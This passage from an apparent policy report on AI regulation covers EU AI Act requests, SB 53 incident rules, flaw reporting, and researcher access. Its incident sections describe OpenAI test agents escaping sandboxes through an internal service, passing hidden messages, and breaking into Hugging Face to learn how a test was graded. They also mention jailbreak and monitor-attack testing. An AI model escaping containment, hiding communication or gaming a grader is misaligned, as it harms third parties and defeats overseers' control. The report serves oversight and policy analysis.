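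Five summaries are too few to say much about quality. The projects that published early also tended to be open-source ones, which have less to hide because openness is part of their purpose. The missing summaries are the stronger finding. Some were not yet due, because models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027, but the leading companies had released newer models since then. The most likely explanation, which Blankvoort and colleagues give, is that the duty applied but the Commission could not yet enforce it. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported a similar complaint that month from an AI Office official, who said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming while larger ones hesitated to share information, including the summary.

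A complete summary may still be wrong. According to WilmerHale, the Commission will not audit the underlying content, but it can act on complaints and on alerts from its scientific panel.

The first public accusation under California's SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity abilities as "high". The group argued that OpenAI's own framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging work, and that the company had not put them in place. OpenAI disputed this, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant for models that could also work on their own for long periods.

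The dispute is over the meaning of one loosely written passage. SB 53 makes a company's own framework binding, which gives companies a reason to promise less or to write vaguely, because ambiguity is now a legal defence. The law does little to prevent this, since a company may weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### The Commission's first requests for information

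The AI Office began pressing companies within a month of gaining its powers. A request under Article 91, which lets the Office demand documents, must meet nearly the same formal conditions as a request for model access. The first requests were titled "Simple request for information", but according to Mondaq, a provider that ignores one or gives a misleading answer risks the same fines as one that breaks the publication rules.

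The requests almost certainly went out on 24 August, not 29 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, gives the earlier date, and *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had already received them. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, published on the weekend of 29 August. *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (Boursorama, 2026) mentions the post and dates the Commission's public confirmation to 1 September.

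The Commission sent one set of requests to some developers of the most advanced models. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) summarises the questions, based on Virkkunen's interview with the news site Euractiv. The Commission asked how the companies stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model, and how they monitor its use after release. It also asked what access they give outside evaluators and what they do with the evaluators' safety recommendations. Few companies publish a useful answer to that last question, and no state law directly requires them to answer it.

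Virkkunen said the Commission had not written to every such developer because it had already been in close dialogue with some. A company that cooperates informally may therefore avoid a formal request. This is efficient, but outsiders cannot tell whether a company that received no letter had satisfied the AI Office or was still negotiating.

The other set dealt with copyright and training data. According to Mondaq, it went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary nor joined the informal talks. The Commission asked them to supply the summaries and explain how they comply with copyright law. Other accounts count more than 30 recipients across both sets, so the number of companies missing summaries may be somewhat lower.

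In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies, and the recipients included Chinese companies, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A request gives the Commission a written answer that it can later compare with an evaluation's findings, but it does not mean that the company has broken the law.

### Objections to publication duties

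Developers object that detailed reports would reveal trade secrets. The state laws let them redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what it removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. These rules protect secrets well, but they probably allow too much redaction because the company judges its own redactions. Neither California nor New York requires the developer to routinely send the original to the state, but Illinois will let the annual auditor see it.

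The cost to small companies is a weaker objection to the state laws than to the EU's. A start-up with little revenue has to publish only the seven basic items, even if it has trained a frontier model, and all three states let developers include the required information in a model card they would have published anyway. But this leniency means a well-funded company with nothing yet on sale could build a very dangerous model and publish nothing about the risk. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to change the definitions.

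The EU's training-data duty does apply to small developers. Blankvoort and colleagues reply that if small research teams can write a good summary, large companies certainly can. That argument is persuasive for OpenAI and Google, but less so for a small commercial firm whose data comes from dozens of licences, each of which a lawyer may have to read. The template partly allows for this by letting smaller firms list fewer of the websites they collected data from.

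In the United States, companies can also argue that a duty to publish is compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts. Courts usually allow a state to require purely factual and uncontroversial information about a product, under a test from the Supreme Court's 1985 *Zauderer* decision. They are stricter when the state makes a company express an opinion. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and police content such as hate speech and misinformation.

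The first test for AI concerns another Californian law, which has required developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data since January 2026. xAI sued, arguing that the law took its trade secrets and compelled its speech. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The ruling is encouraging for publication duties, but it is early and concerns facts such as where data came from. SB 53 requires more judgement, because a company has to say how it assesses the chance of a catastrophe, and a court might well see that as opinion on a contested subject. Factual fields, such as the number of tasks and the score, would be easier to defend.

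The last objection is that large developers favour such rules because they burden rivals. Anthropic, for example, endorsed SB 53 before it passed. But the law exempts small rivals from nearly all its requirements, and a California Legislature analysis lists the bill's sponsors as Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, all advocacy groups. New York charges large developers for the running costs of the office that supervises them. In Europe, large companies held back their summaries while smaller ones published theirs, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to use the rule against smaller rivals.

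A more plausible complaint is that large developers end up with rules that match what they already do. The findings in SB 53 state that the major companies had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, and a California State Assembly committee called the bill "very light-touch". Such rules do little harm to rivals and require little change from the leading companies. They mainly make it harder for a company to drop or misdescribe the practice when a competitor is about to release something better.

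## Reporting incidents and flaws

Safety frameworks and model reports come out on a yearly schedule or at a release. When something goes wrong, the developer has to send an incident report to an authority within days. A flaw report comes from an outsider who has found a fault and wants it fixed. The rules for both kinds of report have to settle what counts as an incident or flaw, who must report it, how fast and to whom, and how much the public learns.

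### What counts as an incident

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that official definitions of an AI incident mostly require harm to have already happened. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counts an event as an incident only if an AI system has led to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" is similar but sets a higher bar for most kinds of harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes near misses, which are events that could easily have caused harm but did not.

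California's SB 53 uses a narrower term, "critical safety incident", which covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, comes about and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

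Only the last part of the definition can apply before anyone is hurt. This is hard to reconcile with the findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), which describe timely reports as essential for informing authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks". New York's RAISE Act has adopted the same definition but set a shorter reporting deadline.

| | SB 53 | RAISE | EU Code of Practice |
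|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Frontier developers | The same | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | The same | Serious incident involving the model |
| First report due | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
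| Near misses | Only some cases of deception | The same | Not as such |

Article 73 of the AI Act sets similar deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days, but they apply to high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

How a reportable incident is defined matters more than the deadline for reporting it. If someone died by suicide after a chatbot encouraged it, the Code would require the developer to report the death within ten days of learning that its model was involved. SB 53 would probably not require a report, because the developer had not lost control of the model in the law's sense.

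### How OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks, with fewer safeguards than in its public products. The agents (models that act on their own over many steps) worked in sandboxes, isolated computers with no internet access. They could install software through Artifactory, an internal service that was connected to the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents exploited flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet and leave messages for one another.

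Many agents were stuck on a test called ExploitGym and looked for answers elsewhere. On 10 July, one found working credentials exposed online for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Over the next few days, agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took some private data. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages or files, and roughly 700 joined the attack, according to *AI Safety* (2026).

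Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement, but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. *Deviant Machines* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's security software had linked the first signals but had not alerted on-call staff. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed the connection publicly on 21 July.

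According to Goyal and colleagues, none of this triggered a mandatory report under SB 53, because the law covers only death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but SB 53 requires a report of that only if it causes death or injury.

Whether the deception clause applies is less clear than their summary suggests. It exempts only evaluations designed to elicit the deception, and ExploitGym was designed to elicit software exploits. The agents had also begun leaving unauthorised messages in May, during a training run. But the state would have to show that the agents used "deceptive techniques" against OpenAI and materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. A company lawyer could reasonably conclude that no report was required, which is a bad result for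 the best-known AI incident of the year. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, told Mission Local that SB 1047, the stricter bill the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident.

The EU Code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches fits the facts better. It is unclear whether the deadline applied, because the model that drove the attack was for internal use only and the AI Act's duties mainly concern models on the EU market.

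### What a near-miss rule would have caught

In September, Governor Newsom asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The Government Operations Agency published its recommendations in November, in a report that *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites. OpenAI has also proposed an amendment, which would cover conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

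OpenAI's wording would clearly cover the break-in at Hugging Face. It might not cover the weeks before, when the agents had reached the internet but not yet attacked anyone. A broader rule could require a report whenever a model reaches a network or system that its developer meant to keep it out of. The first such event was on 26 May, and an internal team at OpenAI noticed unauthorised internet access in late May.

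| Event | When someone at OpenAI knew | Due under a 72-hour rule | Due under a 15-day rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet | Late May | By 3 June | By 15 June |
| Agents cause an Artifactory outage, and OpenAI opens a security incident | 5 July | 8 July | 20 July |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | 20 July | 23 July | 4 August |

Under the broader definition, even the 15-day deadline would have required a report more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. After the outage, the deadline would have determined whether a report was due before the attack, since the attack began between 8 and 20 July.

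An early report might not have prevented the attack. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board, so their report might have described an ordinary security problem. OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, and the agents were back on the internet by 8 July. But a regulator that had the May report could have asked in July whether the two events were connected. When Hugging Face announced an attack by an unknown AI agent, the regulator would have known to contact OpenAI.

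A reporting deadline works only if it is counted from when any employee or monitoring system identifies the event. If it is counted from when senior managers understand what the event means, a company with poor internal communication gets more time to report.

The usual objection to requiring companies to report near misses is that it would overwhelm regulators with trivial reports. California's lawsuit against OpenAI gives a rough idea of how many reports to expect. The state alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). NetNewsLedger's *California sues OpenAI over safeguards after AI agent hacked Hugging Face* (2026) cautions that these are not 80 confirmed attacks on outsiders, so many of them are probably near misses that the rule would cover.

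If five developers each filed 80 reports a year, the regulator would receive 400, or about eight a week. If each report took two working days to read and follow up, the regulator would need about four full-time staff. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Office had 34 people working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety in July, so hiring four more is affordable.

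Under a looser definition that counted every attempt to get round a restriction, a company that ran ten million agent tasks a month, with one such attempt in every 10,000, would owe 1,000 reports a month. The Hugging Face attack alone could have produced about 700, one for each agent. Sidhu and colleagues list incident counting as an open problem, because nobody has settled when one incident ends and the next begins, or how to count a failure that recurs.

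A workable rule would require a prompt report when a model escapes the company's controls, with one report for each underlying cause. Attempts that the controls stopped could go into the confidential summaries of internal risk that large developers already send California. Those summaries would still show a sharp rise in blocked attempts.

### Who should receive the reports

An incident report can contain instructions for repeating an attack. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed sorting information by who can use it. Details of how a company builds and trains its models would go only to government. Information about safeguards, and about risks and harms, including near misses, would also go to other developers and independent experts. An incident report would describe the dangerous behaviour but omit the model's design and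 training data.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had breached real organisations during cybersecurity tests, because supposedly isolated test environments had live internet access. The causes differed from those in OpenAI's case, but a company that had read a confidential report in June about agents escaping a sandbox would have had good reason to check its own sandboxes.

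Under Kolt and colleagues' reciprocity principle, only developers that contribute reports would receive them. This gives developers a reason to contribute, but those that don't would miss warnings, and they may be the least careful. It seems better to share urgent warnings with everyone and keep the detailed analysis for contributors.

They also suggest removing the developer's name from reports that go to competitors and outside experts, but keeping it in reports to government. There are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess which one a report is about.

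A company may test less if it has to report what it finds. Kolt and colleagues propose protecting developers from legal liability that arises from reporting. California's lawsuit shows why companies might want this protection, since the complaint draws partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. But the protection should be narrow. A law could stop the state from using a promptly filed report as evidence and still let it sue over the break-in using other evidence. Aviation regulators offer similar protection to pilots who report honest mistakes.

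The public may learn very little from incident reports. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, with the details combined and the names removed. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) judges countries partly on whether officials have published records of how they handled specific AI incidents, and a combined, anonymous summary would probably not meet that criterion. A reasonable compromise is to publish a short account of each serious incident once the company has closed the security hole.

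### A common form

In 2025 the OECD published a common framework for incident reports, with 29 criteria. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it covers how people were using the system, how much the system did on its own, and whether several systems interacted. It also covers whether AI was the direct cause or only contributed, with categories such as human error and deliberate misuse, and which groups the incident affected, such as children or businesses.

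The European Commission's form covers causes in less detail at first and leaves firm answers for a later report. A format from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, calls for more technical documents and an assessment of how far the harm can be remedied.

For the Hugging Face incident, the OECD's question about interacting systems would have been essential. The Commission's questions about dates would have been a problem because it asks when an incident started and ended, and when the company detected it, without defining these terms. The start could be the first message in May, the first internet access two weeks later, or the Hugging Face credentials in July. The detection date could be in late May, on 5 July or on 19 July. A company could truthfully choose the dates that made its response look fastest, so the form should include a dated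 list of events.

The first report should be short, and the developer should have to correct it later. If a law demanded a complete explanation within 72 hours, developers would mostly be guessing. OpenAI's initial account described agents looking for test answers. Later investigations, including one by outside groups, found that the trouble had started earlier and involved far more agents, and that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was graded. OpenAI's full technical report came 36 days after its first account.

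### Reports from outsiders

Developers do not see every failure. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. An outsider who finds a fault often has no suitable place to report it, because companies built their reporting channels for conventional security bugs.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard report for flaws in AI systems. The person who finds a flaw would state the system and version affected, how to reproduce the flaw, how serious and common it seems, and whether it has already hurt anyone. The paper also asks companies to accept reports about far more than security problems, and to protect people who report in good faith.

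The standard fields matter because many AI flaws are statistical. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 4% of conversations about overdoses, an engineer who tries the reported prompt once will probably see a harmless answer and close the case. The report has to include the full set of prompts and the number of attempts.

Flaws can also affect several companies at once. Some attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from work on open models, so anyone who warned only one developer would have left users of the other exposed. Longpre and colleagues therefore proposed a coordination centre that would pass a report to every affected company. Security researchers already follow a similar process, in which they tell a product's makers privately, agree on a deadline for a fix, and then publish.

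Fixing a reported flaw is easier in ordinary software than in AI. When OpenAI's agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory, OpenAI told its maker, JFrog, which could fix the product for all its customers. No single company can fix a jailbreak that works on ten different models. Some developers may need months to retrain their models, and nobody can recall a model whose weights are already public. The centre would have to decide when to publish while some systems were still vulnerable, and it should probably disclose that the flaw exists well before explaining how to exploit it.

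Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes the three official reporting channels that the EU opened in August 2026.

| Channel | Who can use it | What it covers | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints tool | Any person or organisation | Suspected violations by providers or deployers of AI systems that the AI Office oversees, but not the duties of general-purpose model developers | No |
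| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a provider, including contractors | Inside knowledge of possible violations | Yes, with a secure inbox for follow-up questions |
| Downstream complaints | Companies that build products on someone else's general-purpose model | Suspected breaches of the model developer's duties | No |

None of these channels works well for a university researcher who finds a dangerous flaw in a general-purpose model. The complaints tool doesn't cover the model developer's duties, and the other two channels are for insiders and downstream companies. All three also deal with violations of the law, while a serious flaw may not break any rule. The AI Office could fix this fairly cheaply by accepting flaw reports from anyone, in a standard form, without requiring them to allege a violation.

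The whistleblower tool is broader than its Californian equivalent. SB 53 protects only employees in critical safety roles, excluding freelancers, outside partners and thousands of junior and mid-level staff, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. These workers may well be the first to notice something odd in a log.

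### Why counts are not rates

The public AI Incident Database had more than 2,000 reports of harm by early 2024, according to Kolt and colleagues. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with what the companies involved had disclosed in their official filings. Public databases can show that a kind of harm exists and give investigators examples to study.

Like pilots' voluntary reports, they cannot show how common a harm is, or which company is safest. Some databases include near misses and others do not. The OECD's monitor relies on news coverage, and the AI Incident Database encourages volunteers with a leaderboard for submissions, so a famous chatbot will collect more entries than an obscure one with the same faults. To get a rate, an analyst needs two further numbers:

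incident rate = reported incidents ÷ (share of incidents that get reported × amount of use)

Suppose company A has 300 reported incidents in ten billion conversations, and company B has 100 in two billion. If people report 30% of A's incidents and 10% of B's, each company had about 1,000 incidents in all. That is 100 per billion conversations for A and 500 for B, so B's rate is five times A's even though B has a third as many reports.

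Companies record how much their systems are used, but the share of incidents that gets reported is harder to find and changes over time. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI improved its monitors to catch more of the behaviour involved, so its incident count could rise even if its agents behaved better. A regulator who treated a rising count as proof of failure would discourage companies from looking for incidents.

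### The records an investigator needs

Whoever investigates an incident depends on what the company kept. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, list the evidence in the order in which it tends to disappear. In a simplified form:

| Evidence | How long it lasts | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Activations in the chips' memory | Gone within or between requests | Whoever runs the model, if it set up a way to capture them |
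| The full text the model received, including instructions and retrieved documents | Lost with the request unless logged | The host or application maker |
| Messages between the model, its tools and the network | Lost unless captured in transit | The host or application maker |
| Logs of requests, answers and routing | As long as the company keeps them | The host or application maker |
| Searchable documents and agents' stored memory | Change as people or agents update them | The application maker |
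| Weights and earlier versions of the model | Stable | The developer |
| Training data and training history | Most stable | The developer |

The evidence that best explains a failure is often the hardest for the victim to get. Dehghantanha and Homayoun give the example of a financial firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm has the logs and can show that its documents and settings do not explain the behaviour, but only the developer can trace it to corrupted training examples. An outside regulator has little more than the harmful answers, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time the regulator investigates.

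For that reason they want a way to prove which model version, settings and documents produced a given answer. The signed version records that help assessors check a test would also work here. Even with the right version, running the same request again may not reproduce the failure, because a model's output is partly random, so investigators need the original output.

Fixing a problem can also destroy the evidence. When OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory in early July, it wiped the agents' message board without understanding what the board was. A reporting law should require companies to copy the affected systems before repairing them, or as soon as possible afterwards if waiting would let the harm continue.

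The law should protect staff records as well. Sidhu and colleagues list approvals, oversight arrangements and the routes staff use to pass on warnings among the things an investigator needs. In OpenAI's case, investigators can learn from a log of the agents' actions how the agents reached the internet in May, but not why the people who noticed did not get the warning to those who handled the outage in July.

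## Deciding who gets in, and protecting testers, users and secrets

Investigators may ask for a company's model weights, logs and internal messages, which thieves, competitors and foreign spies also want. Even a company with nothing to hide therefore has good reason to be careful about whom it lets in. Outside testers take risks too, because a useful safety test often breaks the company's terms of service.

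### The case for keeping people out

The worst leak would be of the model's weights. Anyone who copied them could run the model, remove its safeguards and pass it on. The developer could never undo that leak, whereas a safety test it refuses today can still happen next month. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, as Hurel and colleagues recount in a report for RUSI.

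Trade secrets can be easier to steal than weights, because a person can memorize a secret. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* cites an estimate that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A visitor who passed one such method to a competitor could save it a great deal of money, and the company that developed the method might never find out.

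Information about safeguards can help attackers. An assessor's list of prompts that get past the filters helps engineers fix them, but it also helps a criminal who sees it before the fixes are made. Outside access can also put users' privacy at risk. People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and business plans, and Mozilla points out that many companies' privacy policies promise to keep those conversations private.

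Each additional outside team increases the risk of a serious leak. If each of 50 teams independently had a 1% chance of causing one in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 39% (1 − 0.99^50). Nobody knows the real figure, but a company can supervise its own staff more easily than the staff of 50 other organisations.

### How the risk depends on the access

Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts, mainly through three workshops in late 2025, and sorted the dangers into seven categories. These are theft of the model, reconstruction of the methods behind it, tampering, jailbreaks, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that continues after it should have ended. They then rated how much each kind of access contributes to each danger.

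Every kind of access carried some risk. Even ordinary queries were rated "high" for jailbreaks and "medium" for theft, since someone can train an imitation of the model on its answers. The ability to alter a model's internals ranked as the most dangerous. Stolen passwords and forgotten accounts made the other dangers worse at every level of access.

The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. Most of their real examples did not involve safety testers. In one, attackers stole login tokens from a sales chatbot, and in another, a contractor left a folder about Anthropic's training open to the public. The ratings therefore help rank the threats, but they can't show how likely an assessor is to cause a leak.

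The rating for altering a model also needs care, because Hurel and colleagues define tampering as a lasting change that affects everyone who later uses the model. An assessor cannot cause such a change by fine-tuning a separate copy that the developer then deletes. The copy is still dangerous if stolen, but the developer can reduce that danger by keeping the copy on its own servers.

The finding about passwords and old accounts is probably the most useful, because hardware security keys and accounts that expire automatically are inexpensive and protect the company without making any test less thorough.

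### Five tiers of admission

A sensible scheme would require little from people who request limited access and reserve the expensive checks for those who could do real damage. Here is one version, with illustrative deadlines.

| Tier | Checks | Access | Duties | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | An ordinary account | Public app and API, published reports, a form for reporting flaws | Report dangerous flaws privately first | A person at the company reviews any ban within 14 days |
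| Registered researchers | Identity and a short research plan; no university post needed | Cheaper queries, higher limits, fixed versions | Stay within the plan; leave other people's data alone | An independent reviewer decides within 14 days |
| Vetted researchers | Track record, funding, data security, ethics review | Output probabilities, fine-tuning on the company's servers, usage data in a secure room | Publish the results; take no personal data out | The body that did the vetting, then a court |
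| Accredited assessors | Competence, background checks on staff, a security inspection | Models without safeguards, activations, internal documents, on-site work | Confidentiality; prompt notice of any breach | The accrediting body; a regulator settles disputes over access |
| Regulators | A legal mandate and their own security rules | Whatever the law allows, including weights | Give reasons; protect business secrets | The company can go to court |

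Access should cover a single project and end when that project ends. For example, a professor who passed the checks for a study of hiring bias has not shown any need for a model that will discuss nerve agents.

A controlled setting can sometimes replace a background check. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, 2,244 people tested models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Cohere and others. Although the event was open to the public, the companies were able to exempt the testing accounts from their normal moderation because everyone worked on secure laptops that the organisers provided.

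### Who should decide

The company knows its system best and suffers most from a leak, so it has a strong claim to decide who gets access. But it can also choose people who are unlikely to embarrass it.

When Mozilla looked at six developers in 2024, the companies made nearly all the decisions about access themselves. OpenAI took four to six weeks to consider applications for subsidised access and did not reply to applicants it rejected. Anthropic gave researchers $1,000 of credit but held them to the same usage policy as everyone else. It also gave ten researchers access for climate-related projects through a US government programme, but ruled out research on Claude itself.

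Mozilla proposed that an independent body should select and vet researchers, share out subsidised access and authorise the use of models and data. A public institution could run it, or the industry could pay for it. Mozilla thought a law might be necessary because some companies had been reluctant to work even with the UK's AI Security Institute. Researchers at Stanford had earlier made a milder proposal, in which a review board would recommend projects but the developer would make the final decision.

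Companies have since opened up more, but they still mostly decide who gets access. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme vets security researchers and gives them a more permissive model, though only for cybersecurity work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host outside assessors with access like an employee's. Even a government institute may depend on the companies' goodwill. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the institute's work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary.

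The best arrangement is probably for an independent body to decide who qualifies as a vetted researcher, and for the company to object to a particular project only in writing, on security grounds and by a deadline. The Digital Services Act divides the work in a similar way, and its slow start is a warning that a single office can become a bottleneck. Such an office also needs staff who understand both AI and security. To get round this, Longpre and colleagues suggested in 2024 that several trusted organisations each receive an API key, share it with researchers in their own networks and answer for any misuse. Mozilla also describes this approach. A university that vetted people carelessly would risk losing access for everyone there.

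### What testers risk

Someone who tests whether a chatbot will help write malware has to ask it to do so. The company's terms usually forbid this, so the tester may lose their account during the study. By 2024, both OpenAI and Anthropic had suspended researchers' accounts, according to Mozilla's survey.

Testers also risk being sued by a company for breaking its terms. They may fear that breaking the terms makes their access unauthorised, which is punishable under computer-misuse laws such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. US copyright law restricts breaking the technical locks on protected works, a restriction that could arguably cover some ways of getting past a model's safeguards.

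In 2022 the US Justice Department said it would stop charging good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, CyberScoop reports. Companies can still sue them. The policy also suits AI research poorly, because a chatbot can give racist advice without having a security flaw. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) told US lawmakers that Congress had encouraged protection for security research but not for AI safety research.

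According to Bommasani and colleagues, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for a safe harbour, meaning a promise or law that would protect good-faith testers. Nearly a year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that reward people for finding security flaws, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research. A company that adopts it declares good-faith testing authorised and promises not to take legal action. The company can't withdraw the promise retroactively, and it should not decide alone what counts as good faith. New programmes include HackerOne's older safe harbour for ordinary software by default, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. HackerOne's guide deals with lawsuits but does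 not mention account bans, which are probably the more common problem.

Lawmakers have mostly protected other people, such as some company employees under California's SB 53 and researchers who collect public data under the Digital Services Act.

Company terms remain a poor guide for anyone trying to stay within the rules. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI had in November 2025. All five banned abuse of the platform, which often included breaching its guardrails. Other clauses could catch research that has nothing to do with attacks:

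- OpenAI required its own review and approval for national security work, but the terms did not link to any way of requesting it.
- Anthropic banned systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, although social scientists often study emotion.
- Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek restricted passing a chatbot off as a human, which some psychology experiments need to do.

The study examined what the terms say, so it can't show how often companies enforce them against researchers. A university lawyer may still refuse to approve a project because of the uncertainty. Davidson and colleagues propose a standard "Research Use" addendum that would permit genuine research with ethical oversight, including on sensitive topics.

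A good addendum would protect testers from bans as well as lawsuits, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends for safe harbours in general. The protection would be conditional, and a tester who sold a jailbreak or demanded money for keeping quiet would lose it. Companies might otherwise object that any criminal can claim to be a researcher. They could write such promises into their own terms now, without waiting for a law.

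### Ordinary protections and their costs

The simplest protection is least privilege, which means giving people only the access their task requires. But an assessor who notices something odd may then be unable to follow it up. Charnock and colleagues therefore want on-site assessors to get any further information they request, unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse and explains it to them. OpenAI has sometimes given outsiders less access, having them review its methods and evidence instead of running tests. It said that the experiments in question needed infrastructure few others have. This exposes very little, but the reviewers have to rely on data the company produced.

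Confidentiality agreements cost little and let a company sue a signatory who leaks its secrets. But they cannot undo a leak, and a broad agreement can keep the public from learning about a danger.

On-site work keeps the most sensitive material in the building. The company can supervise visitors, keep them away from unrelated projects and limit what they take home. It can also bar them from working for a competitor for a while afterwards, which is a real sacrifice in a field with few qualified people. Visitors may still overhear things that a remote tester would not.

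Two visits in 2026 show what this kind of access can achieve, and how much less useful it is when visitors have too little time or can't see the relevant data. In March one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors its internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. In the summer METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in at Hugging Face. According to Charnock and colleagues, they could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

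### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is the kind of sealed computing area that attestation relies on. An ordinary attestation check protects a user from whoever runs the computer. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, used an enclave to protect two organisations from each other, so that a company could not see the test questions and the evaluator could not see the weights. The procedure works roughly like this:

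1. The company and the evaluator agree on a test, and one of them rents the machine. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
2. Each side asks the chip for a signed report on the software inside, and compares it with software that it has checked for itself or that someone it trusts has checked.
3. If their programs have to work together, each side can upload a fake model or fake questions for the other to practise on.
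4. Both sides send in the real material through encrypted connections. No code runs until both have approved it.
5. The enclave runs the test, sends the overall scores to the evaluator and shuts down.

The code in step 4 may itself contain trade secrets, so neither side wants the other to read all of it. Each side can therefore black out parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. None of those functions can send data out of the enclave, so the evaluator can be fairly confident that the hidden code will not leak the questions, even without knowing what that code does.

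OpenMined, a non-profit that develops the software for this, first tried it in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK institute. That trial used GPT-2, a small public model, and five rows of public biology data, so neither side risked a real secret. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced the first trials with a company's own model. The audit institute AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute each tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished questions about harmful content.

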